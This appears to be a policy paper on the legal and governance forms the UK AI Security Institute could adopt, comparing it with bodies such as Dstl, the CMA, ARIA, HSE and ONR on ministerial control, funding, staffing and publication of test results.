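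An executive agency is the same legal person as its department. Its staff work for the department, its contracts are the minister's, and its officials can use the minister's statutory powers. It is unlikely to need its own registration under data protection law. If AISI became an agency, a developer that signed an agreement with it would be dealing with the same legal person as now.

An agency is managed differently, by a chief executive whom the minister usually appoints under the Civil Service Commission's rules. The chief executive answers to the minister for the agency's performance and to the department's permanent secretary for its money. The chief executive is also the agency's accounting officer, so if AISI were an agency, MPs could question its head about a bad computing contract, although they could still summon the permanent secretary.

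An executive agency and its department must agree a framework document that sets out who is responsible for what, how much the agency may spend without approval, and how the department can review or dissolve the agency. The agency also writes a corporate plan covering at least three years, which the minister approves, and a yearly business plan with targets. It should publish both plans unless there are commercial reasons not to. AISI might have to leave out the names of unreleased models, but it could still publish how many tests it intended to finish and how much it expected them to cost.

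An agency's budget remains within its department's Estimate, so MPs still do not vote on it separately. But the agency publishes an annual report and accounts, which the National Audit Office audits. The statutory deadline for laying the latest set before Parliament is 31 January 2027 (HM Treasury, 2025). Published accounts would make a cut to AISI's budget much easier to notice, though the Cabinet Office could still make one.

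The chief executive would normally have some freedom over pay, grades and promotion. If an agency wants to vary its terms because of local competition for staff, the Cabinet Office expects it to get agreement from its department, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. AISI's department is the Cabinet Office, so AISI would need agreement from only the Cabinet Office and the Treasury.

Parliament would deal with AISI a little more directly. MPs would write to the chief executive about everyday matters, and select committees would normally take evidence about the agency's work from the chief executive. That could have helped the Business and Trade Committee arrange its meeting with AISI. But the chief executive would still follow the government's rules for officials who give evidence, and the minister would still answer questions in Parliament.

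The Cabinet Office offers departments two ways to govern an agency:

- Model 1 suits an agency that is small or works closely with its department. The chief executive chairs a board of the agency's own managers, and the department's audit committee checks the agency's controls.
- Model 2 suits an agency that is larger or needs more independence. It has a board with a non-executive chair and other outside members, and its own audit committee.

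Model 2 seems a better fit for AISI if the purpose of the change is to reassure outsiders. It would also clarify the chair's role. The chair would run a board that advised and challenged the chief executive, but would not run the institute. The Cabinet Office suggests that outsiders might form a majority on the board where independence is especially important. Even then, the chief executive makes the final decisions, so if the whole board wanted to publish a test result and the chief executive did not, the board could not overrule her.

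AISI is also an awkward candidate for an agency because the Cabinet Office expects agencies to deliver services, often with many routine transactions such as issuing licences, whereas AISI runs experiments and advises the prime minister. The advice is less of an obstacle than part 1 of the handbook suggests, because part 3 lets an agency help develop policy in highly specialist or technical areas as long as this does not overshadow its main job. AISI could probably meet that condition if it left general AI strategy to other officials. HM Treasury also regards agencies as the likelier choice for functions close to the centre of government, which would include those in the Cabinet Office.

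An agency is also relatively easy to undo. The department can take back some of the agency's functions if the department's minister agrees. Closing the agency completely requires approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury and the Minister for the Cabinet Office, and then a statement to Parliament. Parliament has to legislate only if the agency has its own Act. The UK Space Agency, for example, lost its agency status on 31 March 2026 and became part of DSIT (DSIT, 2026).

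### The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) shows that an agency can do secret and technical research. It belongs to the Ministry of Defence and has its headquarters at Porton Down in Wiltshire. Most of its staff are civil servants working as scientists and engineers. According to Dstl, it was a trading fund until 2017 and has since been an ordinary agency within the defence budget.

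Under its framework document, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl)* (2025), Dstl still recovers its running costs by charging the military and civilian departments that commission research. Outside customers pay the full economic cost, and the ministry funds buildings and equipment. If AISI copied this, the Home Office might pay for tests of criminal misuse and the health department for tests of medical advice. AISI would then have several sources of income, but risks that no department wanted to pay to investigate might go untested.

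A defence minister approves Dstl's corporate plan and annual targets but is not involved in its day-to-day management. Dstl has an independent chair and outside board members, so it broadly follows Model 2. The ministry departs from the standard guide by letting its chief operating officer appoint Dstl's chief executive. The chief operating officer is also the chief executive's line manager. The ministry's chief scientific adviser leads the commissioning of research and holds Dstl to account for delivering it.

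This division might be useful to AISI, because one department now sets AI policy, asks AISI for evidence, controls its budget and employs its leaders. Under an arrangement like Dstl's, one senior official could commission the tests while another checked that the institute was well run. Both would still answer to the same permanent secretary and minister, so the division would improve management more than independence.

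For 2009–10, ministers and Dstl's chief executive agreed that the laboratory should deliver at least 90% of completed projects on time and on budget, and that at least 93% of its project feedback should give a satisfaction score of seven or above, according to Hansard's *Defence Science Technology Laboratory* (2009). Such targets make sense for a laboratory with paying customers, but they would need care at AISI. A target for developers' satisfaction would reward the institute for gentle tests, and a target for finishing tests before launch would partly measure whether companies had handed over their models in time.

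Dstl also has freedoms that AISI might want. It has its own grading system, and its fellowship scheme lets leading experts advance without becoming managers. The Ministry of Defence lets Dstl have a separate brand, partly because Dstl competes for scarce skills. Dstl can recruit directly and design its own rewards, but the ministry and the Treasury must approve its total pay settlement. Its staff follow the Civil Service Code, and any intellectual property they create belongs to the defence secretary.

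The ministry's chief operating officer can also suspend Dstl's exemptions partway through the year, after consulting Dstl, if headquarters has an operational or financial need. This power extends to Dstl's ability to recruit. The framework document doesn't give anyone legal powers or responsibilities, so Dstl could not rely on it in court to keep its exemptions.

If AISI became an agency, its chief executive would normally decide when to start, delay or stop a test, within a plan the minister had approved. Ministers could promise in the framework document to stay out of individual tests. A minister who broke that promise would face complaints from the chief executive and perhaps MPs. But the testers would still be the minister's officials, so the minister could legally order them to stop a test unless an Act said otherwise.

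### Non-ministerial department

A non-ministerial department is a separate government department with no minister in charge. A senior civil servant usually runs it, often with a board and an independent chair. Its staff are civil servants, but they do not work for the sponsor department. If the department has its own Act, Parliament usually gives powers directly to the department or an office-holder within it, and officials use those powers without acting in a minister's name.

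Ministers still have a role in non-ministerial departments. A minister usually appoints the board and answers for the department in Parliament, and the sponsor department may set a broad strategy. The Institute for Government notes that political oversight varies from one such department to another. The label is therefore a poor guide to whether ministers can interfere in a department's work, and the details are in its Act.

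A department with its own Act is also less flexible. Ministers can use their general powers to run an ordinary department, but HM Treasury points out that legislation will generally define what a non-ministerial department may do. If Parliament allowed AISI to test "language models" and developers moved on to another kind of system, AISI might have to wait for an amendment before testing it. A broader definition would reduce this risk, but developers would probably object to such a wide power.

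A non-ministerial department usually has its own Estimate, so MPs would vote on AISI's money separately. The Cabinet Office could no longer move that money to other uses, but it also could not easily cover an overspend by AISI. The Treasury would still set the overall budget. Unless it had agreed an exception with AISI, it would also expect AISI to follow central pay controls, even if Parliament had given AISI the power to set salaries. AISI would therefore gain less freedom over pay than its supporters might hope.

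### The Food Standards Agency and the Competition and Markets Authority

The Food Standards Agency and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) are both non-ministerial departments, despite their names. Parliament created the food agency after the crisis over BSE ("mad cow disease"), when critics complained that the same ministry both promoted farming and oversaw food safety. A government that promotes the AI industry and tests its products has a similar problem, though AISI does not enforce any rules. The CMA replaced two earlier competition bodies and investigates mergers, cartels and markets that do not work well for consumers.

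| | Food Standards Agency | Competition and Markets Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Founding Act | Food Standards Act 1999 | Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 |
| Words that create it | "a body" | "a body corporate" |
| Acts for the Crown | Yes | Yes |
| Main aim | Protect public health and consumers' other interests in food | Promote competition for the benefit of consumers |
| Who appoints the chair | UK ministers, with the Welsh and Northern Irish authorities | The Secretary of State |

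The Cabinet Office tells departments that non-ministerial departments usually have separate legal personality. The CMA clearly does, because it is a "body corporate", the standard legal phrase for creating a new legal person. It also carries out its functions for the Crown.

The food agency's status is less clear, because the section that creates it does not include the word "corporate". Other parts of the Act treat it as distinct from ministers, for example by allowing the government to transfer property, rights and liabilities to it. Meat companies have also taken it to court under its own name, but this is weak evidence because the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows people to sue listed government departments by name, including ordinary ministerial ones.

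The Cabinet Office's other examples give its claim little support. Parliament gave the main functions of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, to a group of commissioners, and those of the Serious Fraud Office to its director, so neither organisation needed to be a corporation. The guidance is right about the CMA but unreliable as a general rule. If AISI's supporters want it to sign contracts in its own name, they should put the words "body corporate" in the bill rather than rely on it becoming a non-ministerial department.

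The food agency's Act is a more useful model for AISI on access and publication. The agency can authorise people, including non-staff, to enter food businesses, take samples and copy records for its research. After weighing any need for confidentiality, it can also publish its advice to ministers and other information it holds, unless another law forbids this. A similar provision for AI could let AISI publish a worrying test result without a minister's permission, while leaving out details that would help an attacker.

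Parliament also lets ministers give the food agency orders only if it seriously fails in its duties or if orders are needed to meet international obligations. The CMA normally decides merger cases, but Parliament has let ministers intervene on listed public interest grounds, such as the stability of the financial system. An AI Act could likewise let ministers stop publication on grounds of national security but not because a result was embarrassing.

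Ministers can still apply political pressure within these limits. In January 2025 ministers, who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. This allowed them to influence the CMA's direction without overturning any of its decisions. If ministers appointed AISI's chair and could easily remove them, a ban on interfering with individual tests would only partly protect the institute.

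### "Rarely the right solution"

HM Treasury calls non-ministerial departments "rarely the right solution", mainly because of concerns about accountability to Parliament. MPs can normally challenge the minister who made a decision, but the minister who speaks in the Commons for a non-ministerial department may not have made the decision and may have no power to change it.

The Treasury also objects that splitting one budget into two makes both departments more likely to exceed their spending limits. Suppose the Cabinet Office had a limit of £500 million for running costs and planned to give AISI £60 million of it. If AISI spent £63 million and other teams spent £4 million less than planned, the department would remain within its limit. If AISI were a separate department with its own limit of £60 million, it would exceed that limit by £3 million, and the government would have to ask Parliament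 to approve the extra spending afterwards through an Excess Vote.

The objection about money is valid but minor, because AISI could keep a reserve and watch its spending. The objection about accountability is more serious, but it depends on what ministers should be accountable for. They should have to defend a decision to allow or forbid a dangerous model, but it is less clear that they need to control the tests of how dangerous it is. If AISI only tested models and published results, its chief executive could explain its methods to a select committee, and ministers could explain how they had responded to the results.

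The case for this form is strongest if Parliament wants independent testing by civil servants within the Crown. The Cabinet Office considers it suitable for matters where direct political oversight is unnecessary or inappropriate. With HMRC, ministers decide tax policy but never interfere in an individual taxpayer's affairs. They could likewise decide AI policy and leave the testing of each model to AISI. But the Treasury uses the HMRC example to argue that ministers can stand back from any arm's-length body's decisions, so the example supports separating policy from individual decisions more than it supports this form.

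AISI also does not look much like a typical non-ministerial department. The Treasury intends that form for organisations "of some size" that carry out professional functions. AISI's work is professional, but as a department it would need its own Estimate, accounts and senior finance staff to support a fairly small group of testers. It also gives the prime minister confidential advice, which might become harder if its leaders were legally independent of his government. These problems would matter less if Parliament gave AISI large new duties, such as testing every advanced model before its release in Britain.

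Under an Act like the Food Standards Agency's or the CMA's, AISI's board and chief executive would decide when to order, delay or stop a test. The minister could stop one only by using a power in the Act, such as a right to intervene for national security. Ministers could still put pressure on AISI through its budget and appointments, but AISI could lawfully continue a test despite an order outside their statutory powers. A developer could refuse a test unless Parliament had also made access compulsory.

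## The executive non-departmental public body

An executive non-departmental public body (NDPB) does public work but normally sits outside the Crown. If AISI became one, it would no longer legally be part of the Cabinet Office, and its staff would no longer be civil servants. A minister would still answer for it in Parliament, but could usually give it binding orders only where an Act allowed this. Some proposals would make AISI an executive NDPB.

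Sir Leo Pliatzky coined the term "non-departmental public body" in a 1980 report, according to a guide for departments that the Cabinet Office last updated in 2006. Under that guide, an organisation with executive functions must be able to exist separately. It needs legal personality, which AISI lacks, as well as its own bank account, its own accounts and the freedom to make its own decisions.

### How an Act puts a body outside the Crown

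To create an executive non-departmental public body, Parliament has to establish a new legal person and separate it from the Crown. It did both in the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, which set up ARIA, a funder of high-risk science. Section 1 establishes ARIA as "a body corporate". A body corporate can still act for the Crown, as the CMA does, so a schedule adds that ARIA is not the Crown's servant or agent, has none of its immunities and does not hold property on its behalf.

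Losing the Crown's immunities would expose AISI to criminal prosecution for breaches of workplace safety law. The Crown must follow the same law as other employers, but the safety regulator, HSE, can only censure it for a breach, as *Enforcement against Crown bodies* explains. If a fire in AISI's server room injured an engineer today, the Cabinet Office would face a censure at most.

The rest of the Act has to settle how the body will work. A bill for AISI would need to cover at least these matters:

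- Functions: a statutory corporation can do only what its Act allows, so the bill would have to mention testing models, research, grants and advice to ministers.
- The board: the bill would fix its size and say whether outsiders must be in the majority.
- Appointments: somebody must have the power to appoint and remove the chair, the other members and the chief executive, and the bill could limit the grounds for removal.
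- Ministerial directions: Parliament would decide whether ministers could give AISI orders, and on which subjects.
- Funding: ministers would need a power to pay grants, and AISI would need separate authority to charge a levy.
- Reporting: AISI would owe Parliament accounts and an annual report, and the bill would name an auditor.
- Transfers: staff, computers and contracts would have to move from the Cabinet Office to the new body.

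The bill would also have to say who can act for the corporation. Drafters don't normally rely on the Carltona principle for this, because it concerns ministers and their officials. ARIA's Act lets the agency delegate its functions to board members, authorised staff and committees.

The 2006 guide advises departments to work out which decisions ministers need to keep, because ministers must then answer to Parliament for them. Ministers might keep control of overall policy, hear appeals in individual cases or approve the level of charges.

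### Control, staff, money and legal personality

Ministers usually set an NDPB's strategic framework, appoint its chair and all its non-executive members, and expect it to consult them about the chief executive, according to the Cabinet Office handbook. The board runs the body, whereas an executive agency's board can only advise. Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), ARIA's chief executive should follow the board's directions except in very exceptional circumstances. If AISI had the same arrangement and its board voted to publish a test result, the chief executive would normally have to publish it.

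The staff of an NDPB are public servants but not civil servants. The body hires them itself, and neither the statutory rules on civil service recruitment nor the civil service's nationality rules apply. As an NDPB, AISI could therefore employ an American engineer without seeking an exception, although she might still need a visa and security clearance. ARIA's staff and the outside partners who work alongside them represent 22 nationalities, according to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26*.

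The Civil Service Code would also stop applying, which matters more for AISI than for most bodies because the Code requires testers to report results honestly. DSIT dealt with this at ARIA by requiring whistleblowing procedures and a staff code based on the Cabinet Office's model for NDPBs. AISI's supporters could go further and put a duty of scientific objectivity in the Act.

An NDPB's main income is usually grant in aid. Parliament approves the money as part of the sponsor department's Estimate, and the department passes it on. Under DSIT's agreement with ARIA, the department sets out ARIA's budget each year, and ARIA applies in writing for instalments. ARIA has to keep its cash balance low, and it loses any grant it has not drawn by the end of the financial year, although the department can provide money the next year for outstanding bills. An NDPB has its own bank account, but these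 rules make it hard to save for a bad year. If ministers disliked AISI's work, they could cut its grant without a separate vote by MPs.

Some NDPBs also receive a levy, which is a compulsory charge on an industry. A levy on AI developers would make AISI less dependent on one department's budget. But the companies it tested would then pay for the tests, and would probably lobby ministers to keep the rate low.

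VAT is a smaller complication. ARIA is not registered for VAT because it sells nothing taxable, so its costs include the VAT on what it buys. AISI spends heavily on computing and might need a larger grant if it lost any VAT refunds by leaving the Cabinet Office.

An NDPB contracts and litigates in its own name, which would change AISI's agreements with developers in two ways. First, the Cabinet Office would become a third party, so an ordinary confidentiality clause would stop testers from passing a developer's secrets to officials who write AI policy. Developers would probably welcome that. Second, if a leak from AISI cost a developer £1 billion, the developer would have to sue a body whose main asset might be that year's grant. A developer might therefore reasonably ask ministers to guarantee AISI's debts before it handed over an unreleased model.

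### The Advanced Research and Invention Agency

Ministers promised £800 million for ARIA, which they broadly modelled on the American defence research agency ARPA. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), by BEIS, the business department that sponsored the bill, explває that ARIA should back projects with a high chance of failure and very large rewards if they succeed. Ministers thought ARIA needed unusual independence from them to do this. ARIA is therefore a good guide to how far an Act can limit ministers' control, but a less useful one to testing powers, because it has no authority over companies that do not want its money.

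ARIA may conduct, commission or support scientific research, develop and exploit knowledge, and publish the results. The definition of science includes the social sciences. AISI could do much of its present research under a similarly broad clause, including its studies of whether models manipulate people. The drafters would want to add confidential advice to ministers, and would need a separate clause to let AISI demand access to models.

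#### The board

ARIA's executive members are its chief executive, its chief finance officer and between two and five others. The non-executives, who must be in the majority, are the chair, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and anyone else the Secretary of State appoints. At the end of March 2026 the board had eight non-executives and four executives.

The Secretary of State appointed the first chief executive. Since then the chair has been able to appoint all the executives, after consulting the other non-executives. Each appointment needs the Secretary of State's consent, which can be refused only if that seems "necessary or expedient" for national security. A chief executive can serve at most two terms of up to five years each. Kathleen Fisher, the second chief executive, started in February 2026.

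The rules on dismissal are less protective. The Secretary of State can remove an executive from the board only for national security reasons, but can remove the chair for absence, unfitness or any other reason the minister "considers appropriate". A minister could use that last ground against a chair who had published something embarrassing. The chair also appoints the executives, so replacing the chair would eventually give ministers influence over the rest of the board. Parliament could protect AISI better than ARIA by leaving that ground out.

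#### National security and information

The Secretary of State can give ARIA binding directions in the interests of national security but has no general power to direct it for other reasons. BEIS gives the example of ordering it to end a particular partnership. This power probably affects little of ARIA's work, because most of the research it funds has no obvious connection with national security.

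AISI, by contrast, studies cyber attacks, weapons and the loss of control over AI, so a minister could plausibly cite national security for a direction about almost any of its tests. If Parliament copied ARIA's national security clause word for word, AISI would be much less independent than ARIA. Drafters could reduce this problem by making ministers report every direction to a parliamentary committee, in secret if necessary. They could also bar ministers from using a direction to suppress AISI's overall conclusion about a model.

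Developers would probably worry more about another clause, which requires ARIA to give the Secretary of State any information requested in connection with the minister's functions relating to ARIA. Handing it over does not breach a duty of confidence, and the only exceptions are for data protection and legally privileged material. If AISI's Act contained the same clause, a minister might be able to obtain a developer's secrets despite the developer's confidentiality agreement with AISI. Parliament could limit the minister to information about AISI's spending and management, with a separate route for urgent threats.

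#### Dissolution

Ministers can't dissolve ARIA by regulations until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. After that, they can do so, but they must consult ARIA and get both Houses of Parliament to approve the regulations. Without this clause, ministers would probably have needed a new Act to abolish ARIA.

The protection before 2032 also has gaps. Parliament can repeal the Act at any time, and the Secretary of State "may" pay ARIA grants but is not required to. Ministers could therefore keep ARIA open but give it hardly any money. A similar clause would protect AISI from a sudden merger or closure much better than from a budget cut.

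ARIA's Act did not need amending when ARIA's sponsor department, DSIT, was abolished in July 2026, because the Act gives powers to "the Secretary of State", which in law means any minister who holds that title. AISI was part of DSIT, so it moved to another department that month, whereas ARIA remained the same legal person.

### Freedom of information and procurement

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request information from the public authorities it covers. ARIA is exempt because Parliament did not add it to the list of those authorities. Several other laws, including those on data protection and the taxation of contractors, use the same definition of a public authority, so Parliament had to add ARIA to them by name. Parliament also made ARIA subject to public records law, the public sector equality duty and investigation by the Parliamentary Ombudsman.

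The exemption was controversial. In 2022 the Information Commissioner decided that BEIS could not withhold the evidence behind it, according to *Looking Behind the Curtain* (5 Essex Chambers, 2022). *Revealed* (openDemocracy, 2022) reported that experts who then read the evidence thought it showed that the government's case was weak.

People can still get some information about ARIA, because DSIT could release papers it held and ARIA has to answer requests under the Environmental Information Regulations 2004. This has led to arguments about what counts as environmental information, and Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) accused ARIA of refusing to classify such information as environmental. In a later case, somebody asked about ARIA's climate cooling programme. ARIA first sent a link to its website and, after an internal review, sent copies of the project proposals. The commissioner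 decided that ARIA probably had nothing more to release, according to ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026).

AISI is subject to freedom of information law today because the Cabinet Office is. That law already has exemptions for national security and commercial interests, which should cover most of what AISI needs to keep secret. A complete exemption for AISI would be hard to justify if the purpose of moving it was to make people trust its results.

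ARIA is also exempt from procurement law, which normally requires public bodies to advertise larger contracts and judge bids under set rules. Parliament granted this exemption in *Consequential Amendments* (2022), a schedule to ARIA's Act, and it took effect in January 2023. When Parliament later replaced the procurement rules, it kept ARIA on a short list of excluded authorities that also includes MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. ARIA must still follow Treasury rules on public money, and it has chosen to use open competition to recruit the partners that help turn its research into companies.

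This exemption would be more useful to AISI, which may need computing or specialist testers at short notice. But AISI could get it without leaving the Crown, because Parliament could exempt some of the Cabinet Office's contracts for AI testing.

### Where ARIA's freedoms came from

Only a few of ARIA's freedoms come from its status as an NDPB. Parliament wrote others into legislation, and the rest depend on agreements with the government.

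| ARIA's freedom | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| It owns property, signs contracts and goes to court in its own name | Normal for an NDPB; the Act makes it a "body corporate" |
| It hires staff who are not civil servants | Normal for an NDPB outside the Crown |
| Ministers can direct its work only for national security | The Act |
| Ministers can veto its executives only for national security | The Act |
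| Ministers cannot dissolve it before 2032 | The Act |
| It does not answer freedom of information requests | Parliament's choice not to list it |
| It does not follow procurement law | The Act, and later the new procurement legislation |
| It can exceed normal pay limits for 24 senior roles | The Chancellor's agreement in 2022 |
| It needed only one business case for its first multi-year budget | An agreement with the Treasury |
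| It decides when and how to announce its work | The framework agreement |

The freedoms set out in framework agreements are the easiest to lose. DSIT's framework agreement with ARIA, like Dstl's framework document, gives neither side any legal powers. DSIT and ARIA were supposed to review their agreement by January 2026, but ARIA's July 2026 accounts still relied on the 2023 version.

ARIA's freedom to publish has better protection than the table suggests. The framework agreement gives ARIA control over its announcements, but ARIA also has a statutory power to publish scientific knowledge, and ministers have no statutory power to direct it not to publish except for national security. Even if ministers ended the agreement, they would still need another legal basis to stop ARIA from publishing a finding.

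Parliament could have created an NDPB with the same name, board and budget but let ministers give it orders about anything. AISI's supporters therefore need to look at the clauses on directions, publication and dismissal if they want to protect test results.

### NDPBs that belong to the Crown

Three NDPBs are part of the Crown and employ civil servants, according to the Cabinet Office handbook. One is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. The government created the present HSE in 2008 under *Establishment of the new Health and Safety Executive*, which made it a body corporate with its own legal personality. It also provided that HSE performs its functions "on behalf of the Crown" and that lawsuits against it proceed as if it were a government department.

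An executive non-departmental public body receives its money through its sponsor department's Estimate, usually as grant in aid, and may also charge a levy or fees. The Health and Safety Executive looks much like the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in law, but the CMA is classified differently because it is a government department in its own right.

A Crown NDPB might suit AISI well. AISI could sign agreements with developers in its own name, its researchers would remain civil servants, and a board could run it under an Act that limited the orders ministers could give. But the handbook describes the three existing Crown NDPBs as exceptions and tells departments not to create more. The rule has not ended the arrangement for existing bodies, and HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Framework Document* (2025) still treats it as an NDPB.

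The rule doesn't bind Parliament, which could create a Crown NDPB anyway. Ministers who wanted to follow the handbook could get a similar result by making AISI a non-ministerial department with the words "body corporate" in its Act, but they would then have to accept a separate Estimate and the Treasury's doubts about that form. Neither option would let AISI hire outside civil service rules, so both suit people who care more about independent results than about recruitment.

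### What AISI would have to rebuild outside the Crown

The practical objection to an ordinary NDPB is that AISI would have to replace the many benefits it gets from being part of the government. An Act can provide for each of them, but some would be much easier to replace than others.

#### Employment contracts and agreements with developers

Employment contracts are the easiest to transfer. ARIA's Act lets the Secretary of State make a scheme to transfer staff to the agency. Lawyers have long argued about whether civil servants have ordinary employment contracts, so the Act treats them as having one on their existing terms. A scheme can also include protections like those employees have when a business changes hands. If Parliament copied this for AISI, a researcher could move from the civil service to the new body and keep the same job and salary.

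ARIA's Act lets the Secretary of State transfer property and contracts, including rights that are not otherwise transferable. A similar clause could transfer AISI's agreements with developers even if those agreements did not allow it. But developers give access voluntarily, so AISI would still need to persuade each of them to continue. The bill would also have to allow transfers from a Cabinet Office minister, because ARIA's Act covers only transfers from the Secretary of State and a research funding body.

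#### Pensions

Pensions could cause more trouble, because the usual protections for transferred staff do not fully cover them. Civil servants normally belong to a scheme that promises an income for life based on their pay. ARIA has its own defined contribution scheme, in which the employer and employee pay into a pension pot and the employee bears the investment risk. The basic employer contribution is 5%, and employees pay at least 3%.

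A researcher who moved to a scheme like ARIA's on the same salary would probably be worse off. Parliament could avoid this by letting AISI's staff stay in the civil service scheme, as the staff of some other NDPBs do. AISI would then have to pay the higher employer contributions out of its grant. If the Treasury agreed, AISI could also let new recruits choose between a better pension and a higher salary, which might appeal to young engineers who did not expect to stay long.

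#### Security vetting

AISI's staff would still need security clearance after leaving the Crown. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that a new OneGov Delivery Agency would run security vetting and pensions, so AISI's present department is already moving these services to an arm's-length body. The agency could also vet an NDPB's staff, but AISI would need its own security team to decide which jobs needed clearance and to deal with problems afterwards.

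ARIA has lighter security requirements. It must make one executive board member responsible for security, hire a vetted national security adviser and keep in regular contact with the government's security networks. This may be enough for a research funder, but AISI handles unreleased models and detailed methods of attack, so many more of its people would need clearance.

Secrecy law would also need attention. The Official Secrets Act 1989 has stricter rules for "Crown servants" than for members of the public. Employees of an outside body count as Crown servants only if ministers have named the body in an order, though separate rules cover government contractors. Ministers could name AISI in such an order, or Parliament could make its staff Crown servants in AISI's Act.

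#### Access to the intelligence agencies

Working access to the intelligence agencies is the hardest thing to replace. AISI's last interim director came from GCHQ and returned there, working for the Crown throughout. An outside body could still borrow staff, as ARIA does. ARIA's Act allows secondments, and its staff included a few secondees at the end of March 2026. But GCHQ would have to agree with the separate organisation who managed a secondee and which secrets she could share with her new colleagues.

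An Act could let AISI and the agencies exchange information without breaching confidence, and ministers could promise AISI secure rooms and network connections in its framework document. But the Act could not make GCHQ send a sensitive warning to a new body as readily as to colleagues in the Cabinet Office. The agencies would be more likely to share such warnings readily if they knew the people, the building and the computer systems, so ministers would be wise to keep all three the same when AISI became a separate body. Ministers could also run AISI in shadow form for several months, making it legally separate only once its staff had clearance and the secure connections worked.

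## The public corporation

The ONS classifies a publicly controlled body as a public corporation only if the body covers most of its costs by selling goods or services in a market. AISI is publicly funded, so it would first need to earn enough from sales to meet this test.

### A legal form and a statistical class

A statutory corporation is a legal person that Parliament has created by Act, whereas a public corporation is a category in the national accounts. ARIA is a statutory corporation but not a public corporation, because it depends on a grant. The UK National Nuclear Laboratory is an ordinary company that the government owns, but it says the Office for National Statistics (ONS) classifies it as a public corporation. The BBC is a corporation in law, but the ONS (2025) counts most of it as part of government.

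A bill that made AISI a "body corporate" would therefore give it legal personality without changing its ONS classification. Earning money from customers would not make AISI a legal person.

Ministers might want AISI classified as a public corporation for statistical purposes because central government bodies face pay controls and have to follow *Managing Public Money*, as the Office for Statistics Regulation notes.

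### The market test

Statisticians look first at how a body sells its work. Only if they are satisfied do they compare its sales with its costs.

A body that only provides support services to its own group, such as cleaning or accounting, does not qualify as a public corporation. A body that sells mainly to the government normally needs to have won the work in open competition. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did not qualify because it supplied only the government and had not competed for the work. A public corporation must also behave broadly like a business, with a reason to adjust what it supplies, and charge "economically significant" prices, meaning ones that substantially affect how much the producer will supply and how much customers want to buy.

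Suppose a test of a model's safeguards cost AISI £200,000 to run. If AISI charged that much, hired more testers when orders rose, and lost orders to private laboratories when it raised its price, the price would be economically significant. If it charged £500, the price probably would not be economically significant, because the number of tests would depend mainly on ministers' funding.

In the second stage, sales must cover more than half of the body's production costs over several years, usually at least three, so a body can pass without making a profit. If sales cover less than half, public money pays for more of the output than customers do, and ministers' funding decisions may matter more than demand. The exact threshold is a convention that lets statisticians treat different industries alike.

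The Cabinet Office sometimes describes the threshold as a share of income rather than costs, which can give a different answer. Suppose a body has costs of £100 million, sales of £45 million and other income of £30 million. Its sales are 60% of its income but only 45% of its costs, so it fails the test.

Grants, dividends and taxes do not count as sales. Production costs include wages, bought-in goods and services, wear on equipment, some taxes and net interest, but not the purchase price of a new computer.

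A new body has no accounts to examine, so the ONS can classify it from its business plan and check the result a few years later. The ONS classified TfW Fibre, which offers network services to internet providers in Wales, as a public corporation before the company was fully operating. TfW Fibre had forecasts, interested customers and competitors. AISI would need similar evidence that developers were willing to pay.

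### When a charge is a fee and when it is a tax

A tax is compulsory and "unrequited", meaning that the payer gets nothing of matching value in return. A compulsory charge can still be a fee if the regulator does real work for the payer and charges in proportion to the cost. The Office for National Statistics (2019) gives the driving test as an example, because examiners check each candidate's skill. Other charges fail for different reasons:

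- Visa charges are taxes because the Home Office sets them above the cost of handling applications and spends the surplus on other work, such as stopping drug smuggling.
- Land Registry charges for registering a property are unrequited because they depend on the property's value, however much mapping the registry has to do.
- Levies for the Financial Services Compensation Scheme are taxes because they mainly benefit the firms' customers and the wider industry.

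Companies House, which keeps the public register of companies, got more than three-quarters of its revenue from charges for registering companies and for their annual confirmation statements. In its *Ex-ante advice on the classification of Companies House* (2018), Eurostat agreed with the ONS that these charges were taxes, because companies paid the same amount however much work they caused and the public could use the register for free. If AISI charged every developer the same amount and published its results, statisticians could classify its charges as taxes for similar reasons.

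Even a genuine fee may not count as a sale. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) charges drug companies the full cost of its checks and licensing. The companies have no other regulator to use, so the ONS decided that the fees were not economically significant and placed the agency in central government. The Cabinet Office's 2016 handbook, however, allows some regulatory charges to count as sales where the payer benefits significantly, "for example through quality testing". That seems to describe AISI's work, but the ONS makes the decision, and its account of the MHRA case is more recent than the handbook.

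The IMF has published a proposal for a stricter international rule, in line with the 2025 revision of the global standards for national accounts. It would treat payments for compulsory, non-transferable government licences as taxes by default. If Britain adopted the rule and Parliament required a licence for each advanced model, the licence fee would probably count as a tax even if it exactly covered the cost of testing.

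The distinction also affects who can spend the money. Departments can generally spend fee income, but they must pass tax revenue to the Treasury or accept an equal cut in their funding. AISI's supporters would need the Treasury's agreement before relying on a levy.

### The Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Civil Aviation Authority

Two regulators that get most of their income from charges call themselves public corporations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects nuclear sites. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates airlines, airports and other parts of aviation.

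| | ONR | CAA |
|---|---|---|
| Founding Act | Energy Act 2013 | Civil Aviation Act 1971, since replaced by the 1982 Act |
| Income from industry | Nearly all | Nearly all, with some public money for work such as regulating spaceflight |
| Ministers' powers of direction | General directions, but normally not on an individual regulatory case | Directions on listed grounds, such as national security and international obligations |
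| Staff | Public servants, not civil servants | The CAA's own employees, not civil servants |
| Classification | Public corporation, by its own description | Public corporation, by its own description |

According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), ONR received £99.5 million in fees and charges that year for work that cost £99.6 million. The Department for Work and Pensions, its sponsor until August 2026, paid a grant for work that ONR can't charge for, such as fire safety. Some of the fees come from publicly owned parts of the industry, including the Sellafield nuclear site.

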